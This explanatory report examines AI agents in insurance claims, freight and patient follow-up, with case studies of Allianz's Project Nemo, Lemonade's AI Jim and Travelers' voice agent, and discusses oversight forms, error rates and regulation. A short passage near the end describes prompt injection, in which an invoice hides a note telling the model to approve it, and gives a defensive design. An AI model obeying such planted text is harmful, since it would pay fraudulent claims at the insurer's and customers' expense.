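# AI agents in insurance claims, supply chains and care coordination with limited human oversight

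## What the agents do and how people oversee them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, usually a language model like those behind chatbots. It plans and carries out steps towards a set goal, using tools such as databases or a telephone line. Insurers, logistics firms and health organisations now give agents work that clerks, brokers and nurses used to do from start to finish. An agent may take a customer's first report of a damaged car (the "first notice of loss") and arrange the payment, find a lorry for a load, or ring a patient a few days after an operation. Follow-up calls like this are part of care coordination, the work of keeping a patient's treatment connected through calls, appointments, referrals and medicines.

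The three industries have little in common except that each has a large volume of mostly routine work, in which a small share of cases matters very much. This makes the work tempting to automate, but also makes it hard to say how much an agent should do before a person reviews it.

### Agents, rules and scores

Companies automated parts of these jobs long before language models. In the older method, a programmer writes fixed rules that specify what the program does when a given event occurs. A statistical model instead calculates a predictive score, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and takes no further action. IT Supply Chain's *Beyond automation* describes agents, by contrast, as planning and carrying out several steps on their own within boundaries that people set.

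When a claim for a cracked windscreen arrives with the date missing, a fixed rule rejects the form. A scoring model might rate the claim 8% likely to be fraudulent and leave it in the queue. An agent can ask the customer for the date, read the answer, check whether the policy covers glass, compare the garage's invoice with usual prices and pay the claim. When a lorry runs late, a rule sends an alert and a scoring model estimates the arrival time, while an agent rings the driver and moves the unloading slot. After an operation, a rule sends every patient the same text message on the third day and a scoring model ranks patients by their risk of returning to hospital. An agent talks with the patient, asks about swelling if the patient mentions pain, and books an appointment or fetches a nurse.

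The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) warned buyers of supply chain planning software about "agent washing", in which sellers relabel conventional automation as agentic. It said most of the agentic features then on sale interpreted queries, made recommendations or held conversations, and changed little about how planners reach decisions. A rough test of any such claim is whether the software can move money or book a lorry without further human action, or only produces a draft.

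### Limits, escalation and three forms of oversight

An authority limit sets what an agent may do on its own. Such limits are much older than AI agents. A junior claims handler, for example, may settle claims up to a set amount and must ask before going above it. A limit can be an amount of money, a list of permitted drugs, or a type of decision, such as when an agent is allowed to approve requests but not to refuse them.

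When a case falls outside the limit, the agent escalates it by handing it to a person. The agent can also escalate when a patient mentions chest pain, a customer asks for a human, or the model's confidence in its answer drops below a threshold. Forrester's *Agentic AI In Insurance* recommends that insurers build in such triggers before launch, together with decision logs and reasoning that someone can replay afterwards. Some triggers are more dependable than others. Ordinary code can check whether a payment exceeds $500, but models often have high confidence in wrong answers, which a confidence threshold doesn't catch.

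People can oversee the agent in three ways, which require very different amounts of staff time. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day (the numbers here are invented).

Under *approval before action*, a person must confirm each decision before it takes effect. Reviewing 1,000 claims at four minutes each takes about 67 hours, or a day's work for nine people, and customers also have to wait for a reviewer. Someone sees every case, but a reviewer who has agreed with the software two hundred times this week may approve its next decision without checking it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. A later section covers experiments on whether reviewers catch errors.

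Under *exception handling*, the agent completes the ordinary cases and passes the rest to people. Insurers call the first part straight-through processing, meaning that no person is involved from start to finish. If the agent passes on one claim in ten, and these harder claims take fifteen minutes each, the staff's work on 1,000 claims falls to 25 hours. This arrangement misses errors that the agent makes with high confidence. If it misreads an invoice this way, it doesn't pass the case on, so the staff who could have spotted the error never see it.

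*After-the-fact audit* takes the least staff time. People check all or a sample of the decisions after they take effect, and checking a 2% sample, or 20 claims, takes about five hours. Auditors can compare finished cases and see patterns that a single case wouldn't show, such as one garage overcharging forty times. But an audit can't stop a wrong decision from taking effect, and small samples often miss rare errors. If 1% of the day's decisions are wrong, a sample of 20 has about an 18% chance of including any of them.

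Firms mix these forms. An insurer might let an agent pay small claims alone, audit a sample of the payments and require a person to approve every refusal. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, describes a similar range for generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. Staff can prompt a tool for help, or an assistant can draft a whole contract or recommendation for a person to validate. EIOPA expects agents that run with little or no human intervention to follow. The law sometimes requires a particular form, as discussed in the section on legal responsibility.

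### Errors that differ in kind

It makes sense to mix forms of oversight because different mistakes harm different people. A wrong payment costs the insurer money and shows up in its accounts, so the insurer has a motive and a means to notice it. The authority limit also caps the loss on each case.

When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer bears the cost and the insurer's accounts look slightly better. The insurer may learn of the mistake only if the customer objects, which takes time and persistence that someone who is ill may not have. The same is true of prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, but a wrong refusal there can also delay the treatment.

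Missing a symptom may cause irreversible harm. If a patient mentions a sore calf on the fourth day after surgery and the agent records it as ordinary soreness, a blood clot may go untreated, and an audit the following month would be too late to help. Freight errors, like wrong insurance payments, mostly cost money, as when somebody pays for an empty lorry, but an error with a refrigerated load of medicines could also harm patients.

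A single accuracy figure doesn't show how serious an agent's errors are. Two agents could each be right in 990 of 1,000 cases, but one might overpay ten claims by $100 each, costing its owner $1,000, while the other might tell ten patients with warning signs to rest at home.

### Two pieces of arithmetic

Accuracy figures also tend to describe single steps, whereas an agent performs many. To handle a claim, an agent might record the report, find the policy, check the cover, read the invoice, look for fraud, calculate the sum and pay. If each of these seven steps is 99% reliable and the steps fail independently, all seven go right about 93% of the time (0.99⁷), so about 680 of every 10,000 claims contain an error. If each step is 95% reliable, all seven go right only about 70% of the time.

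The result depends less on whether failures are independent than on whether a later step catches them. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 93% of claims get through without a failure in the worst case, where no two failures fall on the same claim. If all the failures fell on the same claims, the figure would be 99%. A payment system that rejects nonexistent policy numbers turns an early error into a delay, but a misread invoice with a plausible total goes through undetected.

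The second calculation applies when a firm reports that its agent handled *n* cases and caused no serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without it is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives very nearly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence bound. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* cases.

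An agent could make 300 telephone calls without harm and still have a true harm rate of 1%, which at 100,000 calls a year would mean 1,000 patients harmed. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without harm. These estimates hold only if the cases resemble those the agent will handle later and if someone was in a position to see any harm, so a firm that never called the patients back cannot claim that its calls caused none.

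### How consistent current models are

The figure of 99% per step was an assumption. The best recent evidence on how close the underlying models come to it is from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). These Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. They put each question to each of 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer every variant in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers.

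The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When all sixteen answers had to be right, they averaged 86%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. Little of the drop is due to a lack of ability, because each of the five could solve essentially every family of questions at least once. The smallest models did far worse. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 69% on one try to 19% on sixteen, a concern for any firm that picks a cheap model for high-volume work.

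The 86% does not measure how often an agent would err on claims or calls. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had stumped at least one of the models they used during writing, so models should do better on everyday questions. But each question was a single exchange without tools, and an agent's early mistake can spoil everything it does afterward. Human testers, working alone and without tools, also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right on one attempt.

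Within one model, failing one variant of a question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, so the simple multiplication above comes fairly close. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly on all four tries. Four independent questions at that rate would give 77.4% for a family, and the measured figure was 80.5%. Different models, however, tended to fail the same questions, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. An insurer that has a second model check the first therefore gets less protection than the multiplication suggests. Asking the same model again also has limits, since on average about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

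Misperceived images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Most of these errors were misjudged positions or directions, or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning, the usual remedy, barely helped with them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its sixteen-answer score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55% to 98%, but its score on vision questions only from 67% to 70%. This is a problem for claims work, which relies on photographs of damage and scanned receipts. The exam did not test mishearing, so these results have little bearing on telephone agents.

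### How many firms let agents act alone

Autonomous AI agents appear to be far less common than the talk about them would suggest, based on the available counts. The most direct figure comes from freight. Talking Logistics' *AI Today in Transportation Management* (2025) reports a survey run with Transporeon, which sells freight software. Some 44% of shippers used some form of AI in planning transport, but only 1% reported advanced capabilities such as autonomous decision-making. According to Transporeon's *Transportation Pulse Report 2026*, about half of the roughly 230 companies surveyed were shippers, so 1% is about one company. Transporeon collected the answers in August and September 2025, more than a year ago, so adoption may have changed since.

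The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics also found, in about 20 interviews, that freight professionals used AI mainly to support decisions and still relied on Excel and email. But counting the firms that use agents understates how much freight involves them, because a few very large brokers are far ahead of the rest. Transport Topics reports that one of these brokers, C.H. Robinson, has more than 30 agents carrying out millions of tasks.

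The broadest survey of AI in insurance is EIOPA (2026), which covers 347 insurers in 25 European countries. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) counts 84 agentic uses among the 957 that insurers described, most of them in early development. Those already in production include chatbots that give information about claims and systems that summarise customers' calls, neither of which pays or refuses claims. The answers are already old, since insurers had to respond by 15 July 2025 (EIOPA, 2025).

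Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026) reported in October on a newer survey by Sapiens, which sells insurance software. The survey found that 16% of respondents had adopted agentic AI, while 87% called it a priority and 67% expected autonomous AI within three years. Only the 16% figure measures current use, and adopting an agent does not mean letting it act alone. Forrester judges that most insurance agents in production support existing work and leave the material decisions to people.

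Figures for finance as a whole are higher, but they can't be taken as figures for insurers. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. More than half of those firms were fintechs, which were ahead of the older institutions. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap between 23% and 58%, since "autonomy" can cover anything from sorting email to moving money.

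Gartner (2026) forecast in March that software would resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031, and advised companies to limit full automation to low-risk decisions for now. Two months later, it said that vendors who promised end-to-end autonomous planning before 2027 were overstating what was possible.

There seems to be no comparable count of how many hospitals and clinics use agents, or even plan to. The evidence on agents that phone patients or renew prescriptions comes from individual deployments and trials, several of them reported by the companies that built the agents.

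## Allianz and food-spoilage claims in Australia

Project Nemo is a group of AI agents that the German insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle only claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts off the power. Home contents insurance typically covers this loss. The claims are small but arrive in surges, just when claims staff are busy with damaged buildings.

Food-spoilage claims are easy to automate. Weather records show whether there was a storm, most claims are for AUD 500 or less, and a wrong payment costs Allianz little. Even so, Allianz announced that a person would make every payment decision. Its later descriptions leave some doubt about whether a person still does.

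### One claim, seven agents

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (November 2025) explains the system through an imaginary customer named Laura. Her home in Adelaide loses power for 20 hours, AUD 250 worth of food spoils, and she files a claim online. A planner agent starts the workflow, while a cyber agent oversees data security. The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoilage in severe weather, and the weather agent looks for a weather event that matches her claim. The fraud agent checks for signs of fraud. The payout agent calculates the amount and reports it to the planner. Finally, the audit agent reviews the process, summarizes what the agents decided, and passes the summary to a human claims handler, who decides on the payment.

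The coverage, weather, fraud and payout agents determine what Laura gets, and a mistake by any of them can make the result wrong, since errors compound over a chain of steps. The weather check confirms that there was a storm, but Allianz mentions no check with the electricity company on whether Laura's street lost power, or for how long. The claims process could therefore pass a customer who never lost power, and might reject one whose power failed the day after the storm.

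The handler reads the audit agent's summary of the claim. Allianz doesn't specify whether handlers also open the policy and the weather data, or how long they spend on each case. From a summary alone, a handler could notice an odd conclusion, such as a payout of AUD 2,500 for one fridge. If the coverage agent misread the policy and the audit agent repeated the mistake as fact, the handler would find the error much harder to notice.

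### The speed figures

Allianz says Laura's claim reaches the final human review less than five minutes after she files it, but she isn't paid until later. Thomas Baach, who runs core insurance platforms at Allianz Technology, said claims under AUD 500 take one day "or even just hours" to process. Nearly all of that time must go to waiting for a handler, the handler's decision and the payment.

Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, said the system was cutting processing and settlement time by 80%. Allianz has given two baselines for the improvement. Baach said in November 2025 that a food claim could previously take "four days or more". *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026) reports a fall from around seven days to less than one for claims under AUD 500. An 80% cut from four days leaves about 19 hours, which fits the new time, but going from seven days to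 less than one takes a cut of more than 85%. The figures may cover different claims or different storms, but nobody outside the company can tell without the number of claims behind each.

Allianz has also become more cautious about the 80% figure. When Allianz Australia (2026) announced an industry award for Nemo in April, it wrote that the system "has the potential to" reduce average times by that much, and described it as "piloted in Australia". Either a small number of claims in the pilot or legal caution could explain the wording.

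Baach blamed the old delay on the claims teams' focus on more complex cases, which means that food claims spent most of that time waiting in a queue, not being checked. Two handlers assigned only to food claims in the week after a storm might also have shortened the queue. Allianz could have measured how much the agents add by sending half of the food claims from one storm through Nemo and the other half to a small dedicated team, but it has published no such comparison. Comparing one storm season with the next is weaker evidence, because queues are shorter in a mild season whatever software the insurer uses.

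### Errors and the dashboards

Allianz has published results only on Nemo's speed. It has not given the number of claims, the share that the agents got wrong, or how often handlers overruled them. Outside coverage doesn't include these figures either. Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* repeats the ones the company published. The April award, from the comparison service Canstar, was for uniqueness, impact and value to customers. Allianz also came first in the Evident AI Index for Insurance (Allianz, 2026), but that index uses public data to rate 30 insurers on talent, innovation, leadership and transparency, and doesn't test whether claims are decided correctly.

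Allianz managers have dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with the actual outcomes of claims, so that they can detect deviations early. Suppose the coverage agent misreads a newly worded clause and starts recommending that Allianz refuse valid claims. If handlers overrule it, the dashboards show a discrepancy that somebody can investigate, but if they accept its recommendations, outputs and outcomes match and nothing looks unusual. A successful complaint might later change the outcome, though few people will pursue a long dispute over AUD 250 of food.

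Even the overrule rate would be hard to interpret on its own. If handlers reversed 5% of recommendations, they would evidently be reading them. A rate near zero could mean that the agents are very good or that the handlers approve recommendations without checking them. Allianz could find out which by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue, or by having someone rework a sample of claims from the original documents without seeing the agents' summary.

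### Who approves the payment

In November 2025 Janssen said of Nemo, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." The agents made recommendations, but a claims professional had final responsibility, so no claim could be paid without human approval. The AUD 500 figure refers to the size of the claims, not to an amount the agents may spend.

By March 2026, Allianz was writing that "potential rejections are escalated to experienced claims handlers" and that staff are trained to interpret and challenge the AI's recommendations. It did not repeat its earlier statement that a person decides on payouts. If only potential rejections go to a person, then the agents pay Laura themselves, and people in Nemo now handle exceptions instead of approving each payout beforehand.

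The word "escalated" gives this reading some support, since it would be an odd choice if every claim went to a person anyway. Allianz also defined human oversight more loosely in March than in November. It had said that experienced professionals "review and confirm outcomes", but now said that designated people monitor the use of AI and can intervene or correct its results.

Other evidence suggests that people still decide. Five days after the March article, Allianz (2026) published a Q&A in which it said employees "remain the final decisionmakers". This is weak evidence because the statement covers all of the company's AI, including software in Germany that pays claims by itself. The dashboards are slightly better evidence. If the agents' approvals took effect automatically, output and outcome would match for every claim they approved, barring later corrections, and there would be much less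 to compare. Both statements could also be accurate if ordinary handlers confirm payments and more experienced colleagues deal with refusals.

The wording changed, but nothing Allianz has published establishes that the practice changed too. Only the November statement makes clear who decides on an ordinary Nemo payment, and the company doesn't appear to have withdrawn it. Allianz could remove the doubt by stating what share of food claims it pays without a person's approval.

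Under either arrangement, a person reviews an outright refusal before it reaches Laura. The difference would matter more if the payout agent awarded her AUD 150 when she was owed AUD 250. Under exception handling, she might receive that amount without anyone having checked it, because it is a payment rather than a rejection. Allianz also has a reason to drop the approval step one day, since approvals take up handlers' time in the same week that customers with damaged houses are waiting.

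Allianz may soon have to disclose more under Australian law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that from 10 December 2026 privacy policies must include key details about the use of automated decision-making. A version of Allianz Australia's *Privacy Policy* on a referral site for mortgage brokers in August 2026, before the duty began, covers the assessment and settlement of claims but doesn't mention AI or automated decisions. How much the policy will then reveal about Nemo is uncertain, since Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, was still seeking views on its guidance in May. Its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) discusses what "making a decision" means.

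### Pet insurance in Germany

Allianz does allow automatic payouts in German pet insurance, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. A customer uploads the vet's invoice, and software extracts the text. AI models then check key fields, such as the invoice date and policy number, against the policy data. The system sends uncertain cases to a person. Allianz pays simple claims within a few hours, and staff regularly check a sample afterwards. Allianz doesn't report the sample size or how many mistakes the checks found.

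Fiedler (2026), in *Allianz Versicherungs-AG überarbeitet Tierkrankenversicherung und erweitert Tarifstruktur*, reports that automated processes can handle and pay more than 40% of digitally submitted invoices within hours. The 49.7% figure instead covers all claims, not just digital invoices, and measures what happened over a year rather than what the system can do quickly. Both figures could be true, but neither measures how many of the payments were correct.

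Allianz doesn't explain why it went further with pets than with spoiled food. One likely reason is that pet claims are easier to verify. A vet's invoice comes from a third party, and German vets charge according to an official fee schedule, so the software can check the prices against it. For the contents of Laura's fridge, Allianz largely has to take her word. Claim size doesn't explain the difference, since the new pet policies Fiedler describes cover operations and, in emergencies, up to four times the scheduled fee. Allianz calls the claims it pays within hours simple and everyday, but names no maximum amount.

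The German system also seems to be less of an agent than Nemo. As Allianz describes it, the software follows a fixed sequence of reading and matching, with no planner to coordinate specialised agents. Yet it can pay a customer without human approval, which Nemo can't do, according to the November account.

Allianz uses the phrase "human-in-the-loop" for both. Janssen called it "a core principle across all our AI applications" the same year that software was settling half of the German pet claims. Customers therefore can't tell from the phrase whether a person looked at their claim before the decision. It may mean only that staff check some finished cases and that, as Allianz promises, a human takes over when somebody complains.

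### Motor, health and travel claims

In November 2025 Allianz was exploring agents for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage assessments. It said Nemo's modular design would let it adapt the agents to other products and countries. A claim for a delayed flight, for instance, would need the same coverage, fraud and payout checks, but with flight records instead of weather data.

The most concrete plan for larger claims came in January 2026, when Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The partnership gives Allianz employees access to Claude, including a version for programmers. The companies are also developing agents for multi-step work in areas such as motor and health insurance, from document intake to claims processing. Another project covers systems that log every decision with its rationale and data sources. Allianz said initial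 projects were in progress, but gave no results and no launch date for the claims agents.

The promise about oversight is weaker than the one for Nemo. Allianz employees "take over" especially in sensitive or very complex cases, which sounds like exception handling. The announcement doesn't rule out automatic payout decisions. The logs would help an auditor reconstruct which documents an agent used. The recorded rationale deserves more caution, because the reasons a language model writes down aren't always the ones that produced its answer.

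Allianz already had other AI tools for claims work. In 2024 it launched Insurance Copilot for motor claims in Austria, which answers claims handlers' questions and automates some of their tasks. Allianz Australia won an award for automating travel claims in 2020, five years before Nemo.

Travel Weekly's *AI is shortening Allianz's insurance claims process* gives more recent company figures for travel claims at Allianz Partners, the group's travel and assistance business. The average life of a claim fell from 19 days to four after the company began using AI, and 71% of claims now take 12 hours or less. If both figures measure the same thing, the other 29% must take about 13 days on average, so customers with harder claims still wait a long time. About 65% of claims are eligible for automation, and AI recommends most claims for approval, but software didn't necessarily pay the eligible claims,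 and a person may still review the recommendations.

There is little sign that Nemo has spread beyond food-spoilage claims. At a company event in July 2026, board member Sirma Boshnakova said that AI should make help after car damage faster and more efficient, which is a goal rather than a result (Stockheim, 2026, *Trust as a Strategy*).

Allianz's Australian rivals are also bringing agents into claims work. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* reports that Suncorp planned to use five agents for different parts of the process in 2026. In July, the insurer IAG announced a partnership with OpenAI for claims from natural perils, which can involve the loss of a whole house. Libatique's *IAG bets on agentic AI where conduct risk is highest* (2026) reports that regulators are watching this area most closely.

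## Lemonade and Travelers: claims taken and paid by software

Lemonade, a New York insurer that began in 2015, covers the homes, belongings, pets and cars of about three million customers. Its software pays many of their claims before any employee has seen them. In Allianz's Project Nemo, by the company's clearest account, a person decides on every payout, even one of AUD 250. Lemonade dropped that step early. Claims Journal's *Lemonade Boasts Claims Settlement Speed Record, AI Jim Answers Questions* (2017) describes a December 2016 claim for a stolen parka worth $979. Lemonade says its bot approved the claim and sent the bank payment instructions within three seconds.

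Travelers, a much larger US insurer, has automated less of the claims process than Lemonade. Its voice agent takes reports of car damage by phone, but people apparently settle the claims.

### How AI Jim sorts claims

Lemonade calls its claims bot AI Jim. A customer describes the loss in a chat, records a video about it, adds receipts or sometimes a police report, and enters bank details. In the parka case, the bot compared the claim with the policy and ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms before it paid.

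According to Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, AI Jim was taking 96% of first notices of loss (customers' initial reports of a claim) without human help at the end of 2025, and software was processing roughly 55% of claims from start to finish. If both percentages refer to the same claims, about 41% of claims are started by the bot and finished by a person.

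AI Jim passes a claim to a human expert when it is "not authorized to settle" the claim or has found something of concern. It chooses the expert by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. The expert opens the claim in Lemonade's management software, which displays instructions for the next steps, alerts about suspicious activity and, where possible, a finding on whether the policy covers the loss. These alerts and findings could introduce automation bias even into claims that people handle.

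Lemonade doesn't seem to publish the limit itself. According to its annual report, it often pays simple theft and standard pet claims almost instantly, while some property damage and liability claims take longer. In many cases a person reviews the incident before approval. The parka claim suggests that the bot could pay at least $979 for a theft in 2016, but that was ten years ago. Without a current figure, outsiders can't work out how much a single mistake could cost.

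The 55% is a share of claims, so it also doesn't show how much money the bot controls. A $60 bill for a dog's ear infection and a $60,000 kitchen fire each count as one claim. If the automated claims are mostly small, people still decide where most of the money goes.

The share also seems to have stopped rising. Lemonade put it at about a third in 2020, and its chief claims officer, Sean Burgess, already put it at 55% in Claims Journal's *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception* (March 2025). Perhaps the software already handles most of the easy claims. The definition may also have changed between 2020 and 2025, so the earlier rise is less certain than it looks.

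### Whether the bot may refuse a claim

In 2021 Lemonade wrote on Twitter that its AI picked up "non-verbal cues" of fraud in customers' claim videos. After an outcry, the company deleted the posts and promised in a statement, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims." It explained that "non-verbal cues" referred to facial recognition, which flags claims that one person files under several identities. Human investigators then review the flagged claims.

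The promise was hard to reconcile with what Lemonade had told investors a year before. KTVZ's *This $5 billion insurance company likes to talk up its AI*, a syndicated CNN report, quotes Lemonade's filing for its stock market launch, according to which AI Jim settled about a third of cases by "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention". A spokeswoman, Yael Wissner-Levy, said that AI Jim was a brand name for all of the company's claims automation, and that much of it wasn't AI. She said the bot could reject a claim "based on rules", such as those that check whether the customer has an active policy and whether the loss is smaller than the deductible, the part customers pay themselves.

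AI Jim could refuse claims in 2021, and Lemonade's annual report for 2025 still describes claims as "often paid or declined" through it within seconds. That passage doesn't specify whether all of the refusals come from fixed rules.

The distinction between rules and AI has some merit. A rule that compares a claim with a $250 deductible gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check that answer later. But if a model supplies the amount and misreads an $890 invoice as $89, a correct rule will reject a valid claim. Lemonade could then truthfully say that no AI rejected the claim, even though an AI error caused the rejection.

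Partial refusals are a harder problem for the promise, because they count as payments. If the bot pays for three of the five items on a vet's invoice, it has refused to pay for the other two.

### Cost per claim and the loss ratio

Lemonade warns investors that its algorithms may not work as expected. The warning's heading lists overpaid claims as a possible result, and its text adds that the company may "incorrectly pay or deny claims". Lemonade also warns that service and profits may suffer if people can't keep up with the work its bot leaves them. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence that anything has gone wrong. They do show that Lemonade considers both incorrect payments and incorrect denials possible.

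The figures Lemonade publishes to show that automation works are about money. Burgess said the cost of handling a pet claim was $65 in 2020. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* puts it at $44 in 2021, $19 in 2024 and $14 in 2025. The saving is large, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But handling cost covers the work of deciding a claim and excludes the payout, so a bot that approved every claim without checking it would have a very low handling cost. Overpaying by an average of $5 a claim in 2025 would cancel that year's $5 saving without changing the $14 figure.

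Lemonade's gross loss ratio, roughly the share of premiums it spends on claims, fell from 73% in 2024 to 64% in 2025. The company mainly credits better pricing and selection of customers. It also declined to renew some policies that failed its criteria. Neither factor depends on whether its bot decides claims correctly.

Mistakes can also cancel out in the loss ratio. Suppose an insurer collects $1 million in premiums and owes its customers $640,000. If it wrongly withholds $30,000 from some customers and overpays others by $30,000, its loss ratio is 64%, the same as with no mistakes. If it only withheld the $30,000, the ratio would improve to 61%. A worse ratio doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions either. Cueto (2026), in *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money*, reported in November that Lemonade's ratio was rising while premiums grew 34% to $1.55 billion. Storms or new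 customers could explain the rise in the ratio without any change in the bot.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Lemonade Throws Down the Gauntlet* makes a related criticism of the company's own performance measures. Overhead takes perhaps 20% of each premium dollar and claims take more than 60%, so an insurer that processes claims cheaply can still lose money by covering bad risks.

Burgess said Lemonade monitors accuracy and "paying what you owe", but he gave numbers only for cost and customer satisfaction. Satisfaction is a weak measure of accuracy, since an overpaid customer has no reason to complain and one who is underpaid by $15 may never notice.

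### What state regulators found in the files

State insurance regulators occasionally rework claims from their files to check whether the decisions were correct. The most informative result is in the Illinois Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025), for which examiners randomly selected 109 of the pet claims Lemonade paid between January 2021 and September 2022.

They faulted the investigation in 35 of the 109 claims, or 32.1%. In these, Lemonade had paid the wrong amount, failed to deal with every item on the invoice, or both. Given the sample size, the rate among all of the roughly 13,600 paid pet claims was probably between 24% and 41%. In 23 claims, the customer received a wrong explanation for a partial refusal, or an approval email that misidentified the item or the amount.

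This rate is startling for a product that Lemonade presents as a showcase of automation, but it can't be read as the bot's error rate because the examiners didn't separate claims that AI Jim paid from those that people paid. They also didn't report how many dollars were at stake or how often the mistake favoured the customer. Some of the 35 may be invoices on which somebody overlooked a $10 item. The claims are four to five years old, and the department closed its file in July 2025 after Lemonade sent proof that it had complied.

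The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Examination Report of Lemonade Insurance Company* (2025), which covered claims from 2023, was far more favourable. Examiners reviewed 138 claims from homeowners, tenants and condominium owners and found violations in three, all for missing letters to explain a delay. They didn't look at pet claims, which Burgess says the company handles instantly well over half the time. The contrast may reflect better work by 2023, or itemised vets' invoices may be easier to get wrong. An audit of recent pet claims that recorded whether a person or software made each decision would help to settle this.

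People make mistakes in this work too. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2022) alleged that there were errors and delays in Lemonade's claims and that unlicensed people were doing work that requires a licence.

A faulty software setting affects every file it is applied to, whereas a tired clerk gets only some wrong. Pennsylvania's examiners documented 9,997 tenants' renewals in 2023 that Lemonade had priced with the same incorrect factor. The overcharges totaled $198,069.81, or about $20 a policy, an amount few customers would query. The same factor affected another 16,757 policies in other years. Lemonade has since paid the customers back. The error was in pricing and did not involve AI Jim, but a claims system that misapplied one clause could repeat its mistake in the same way.

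### Travelers' voice agent

Travelers (2026) launched its AI Claim Assistant in February for customers who phone to report car damage. The assistant, built on OpenAI's speech models, looks up policy information, answers questions, takes the details and submits the claim. The customer then uses a website or app to upload photos, start an appraisal, schedule repairs or reserve a rental car. Callers can ask for a live specialist at any point.

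OpenAI (2026) calls the assistant "fully autonomous", but this refers to the conversation. Neither company says the software decides whether Travelers will pay, or how much, and Travelers says the assistant frees its claims professionals to "focus on resolutions". The role they describe is comparable to Lemonade's 96% figure, which covers taking claims, but not to its 55% figure, which covers deciding them.

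The assistant began in eight states and covered the whole country within two months. Travelers handled more than 1.5 million claims in 2025, and a catastrophe can produce over 100,000 in days. One attraction of a voice agent is that it can answer every caller at once, whereas callers to an ordinary call centre would have to wait.

OpenAI reports that 85–90% of customers who use the assistant complete their filing through it. Some of the other 10–15% presumably asked for a person and others hung up, but OpenAI doesn't say how many did each. It also doesn't define who counts as a user, and the rate would be higher if it excluded callers who immediately ask for a person. OpenAI sells the models, so it had an incentive to choose a flattering measure.

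A completed claim can also be inaccurate. The assistant could mishear the date of an accident, or record that the other car was moving when it was parked. An error at this stage is usually less serious than a wrong payment, because a claims professional, an appraiser and a garage may all notice it later. But they may miss it if they treat the record of the call as the customer's own words.

Travelers says its assistant can help customers "make an informed decision about filing a claim". For a scraped bumper and a $1,000 deductible, the right advice may well be not to file. If that advice is wrong, the customer loses money just as if Travelers had refused the claim, but there is no claim file or refusal letter for an auditor to check. To find these mistakes, Travelers would have to review recordings of calls that ended without a claim.

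Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026) also reports that Travelers is moving call-centre employees into other roles. The promise of a live specialist is easy to keep when call volume is low, but if the assistant failed during a hurricane, there might be fewer people left to take the calls.

### AI-made evidence

A bot that pays claims by itself relies on evidence the customer supplies. Receipts and photographs used to be somewhat reliable because forging them well took skill and time. Image generators and language models have made convincing fakes easy to produce, which is probably the main threat to automatic payment.

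A human handler can fall for a fake too, but automation can make the losses larger. The software pays within seconds, before anyone can compare the claim with others that arrive the same day. It also tends to treat similar claims alike, so a fake that passes once may pass again. An authority limit caps the loss on each claim but not the total. Five hundred false claims of $200 cost as much as one of $100,000, and none of the smaller claims would look worth investigating on its own.

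Documents can also contain hidden instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the customer's papers as one stream of text, so it may follow text in the papers as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If an invoice contained a note telling the insurer to approve it, a clerk would call the fraud team, but a model might approve the invoice.

The best protection is to have ordinary code make the decision instead of the model. The model can read the date, treatment and amount from an invoice, and the code can then check them against the policy, apply the limit and release the payment. A malicious document might still make the model misread these details, but it can't raise the limit. Wissner-Levy said in 2021 that AI didn't perform Lemonade's "decline and approve actions", which would be an advantage here if still true.

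The two insurers don't disclose enough to show how common such fraud is. Lemonade says its fraud software has helped it avoid millions of dollars in potential losses, but it doesn't give a time period or number of cases, or separate fraud that uses AI-made evidence from older kinds. Travelers doesn't discuss the subject in its launch announcement.

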